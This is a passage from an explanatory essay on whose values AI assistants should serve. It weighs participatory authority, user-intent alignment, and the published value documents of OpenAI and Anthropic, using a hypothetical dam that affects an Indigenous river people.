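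These cases illustrate how meanings get lost, but they don't prove that giving people more authority would have produced better systems. All three come from Mushkani's own earlier projects, which he did not reanalyse, and all concern cities. He adds 11 expert interviews and proposes an audit of five features, including whether affected people can contest categories and whether they have power or only a voice. He says nobody has validated the audit or shown that it improves governance.

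An assistant built on his proposal would examine the official's question about the dam before answering it. It might tell her that her form has no place to record harm to the river as a relative, that the council has asked for one, and that her comparison will be incomplete until somebody with authority responds to that request. If the council had a right to pause the assessment, the assistant would tell her that too. His proposal comes closer than the others to what many of the 80 want, because they would help define what is being decided.

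But the townspeople are affected too, and some of them may insist that a river is water and that a public assessment should not list it as anyone's ancestor. If both groups have equal authority over the same category, they may reach the same deadlock as they would if each people had one vote. Mushkani answers that institutions can act on a *provisional consensus*, in which they give public reasons, record dissent and allow later revision. That suits categories, since the official can add a row and remove it later, but not the flooding of a valley, which is much harder to reverse.

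Such authority is also easier to arrange for a dam inquiry's own software than for a general assistant, because the inquiry can list most of the people its decision will affect, while no company can list everyone who might be affected by how an assistant represents a river. Mushkani also warns that participation can become unpaid work for communities already tired of consultations. He would pay participants and require those in charge to respond.

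### Following the user's intent

Some alignment researchers believe developers can avoid much of this. They think an AI system needs to understand well what its user is asking for but doesn't need a theory of the good. Society can then, in their view, use markets, laws and public pressure to decide how people may use such systems, as it does with other tools. Smart and colleagues quote one paper that describes its method as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and another that says there is no need to "solve human values" first.

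One reason for this view is that small mistakes matter less when an assistant helps people with their own projects. If it slightly misunderstands a request for a bridge design, an engineer can correct it. If a very powerful system pursued a slightly mistaken theory of well-being as hard as it could, the results might be terrible for anyone whose good the theory left out. Another reason is respect, since an assistant that helps people with their own projects doesn't have to tell a Māori guardian or a townsman how to live.

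This works for many requests about the dam. The assistant can give the power company a cheaper design and the council a draft objection when they ask. But suppose the official asks, "Should we build it?" She intends to find out what would be best, so the assistant can't carry out her intention without some view of what "best" means. It can ask her. If she says she wants the largest total gain in well-being, it can tell her that the dam comes out ahead by 120 in the table. If she says nobody should suffer a severe loss, it can tell her to refuse. But if she replies that she came for advice on that question, somebody has to choose a default for the assistant to use.

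A more serious objection concerns people who are not users. If the official wants a persuasive speech for the dam, an assistant that serves only her intent will write one, and the 80 have to hope that she cares about them. The power company can also pay for far more help than the council, so an assistant that is equally loyal to every user may increase an existing inequality of power. Defenders can reply that protecting third parties is the job of law and government, which is reasonable where the law protects them well. But Indigenous peoples have often had to defend themselves against the law, as the Yawuru did under the Aborigines Act.

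"Follow the user" also doesn't fully specify what an assistant should do, because a request never states everything and the assistant fills the gaps with what it treats as common sense. When the Hawaiian educator asked for lessons in Hawaiian, the assistant filled the gaps from a Western perspective. Defenders could say that it failed to understand her intent and that a better system might not, but that system would need to know a good deal about what Hawaiian teachers value.

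### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about values

Companies that sell AI assistants already have to answer these questions, and two of them have published documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, describes a "chain of command" in which the model gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then to those of developers who build products with it, and then to the user's. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, but only within limits that OpenAI sets.

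This combines a floor with user choice, though OpenAI's limits need not match those Kazeev and Phan propose. The official could tell the assistant to argue from the river people's point of view. The power company could build a product on the same model and, if OpenAI's rules allowed it, tell the model to discuss only electricity prices. The river people could also give instructions as users or developers. If they are neither, they have no place in the chain of command, even when the conversation is about their valley. OpenAI can write rules to protect outsiders without giving them a say.

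Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on 21 January 2026. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic currently intends for Claude, its AI model, and the company uses it in training. It lists several Claude models among its contributors and thanks external reviewers. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the document describes the company's "vision". *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) reports that the constitution is 84 pages long, is addressed mainly to Claude, and gives reasons for the values Anthropic wants the model to adopt.

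Publishing reasons makes a company's choices easier to criticise. The river people could read such a document and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with the preferences of an unnamed pool of raters. But a political constitution usually claims authority from the people who live under it, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution for its own product. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, it is still unclear which outside actors might help shape the document and what it means for people around the world.

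Both companies have invited some public input. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company revises the Spec as it learns from public feedback and from how people use its models. Anthropic took part in the project that asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own, but Peter and Devlin report that for its later models it adopted only one of the principles people had voted for.
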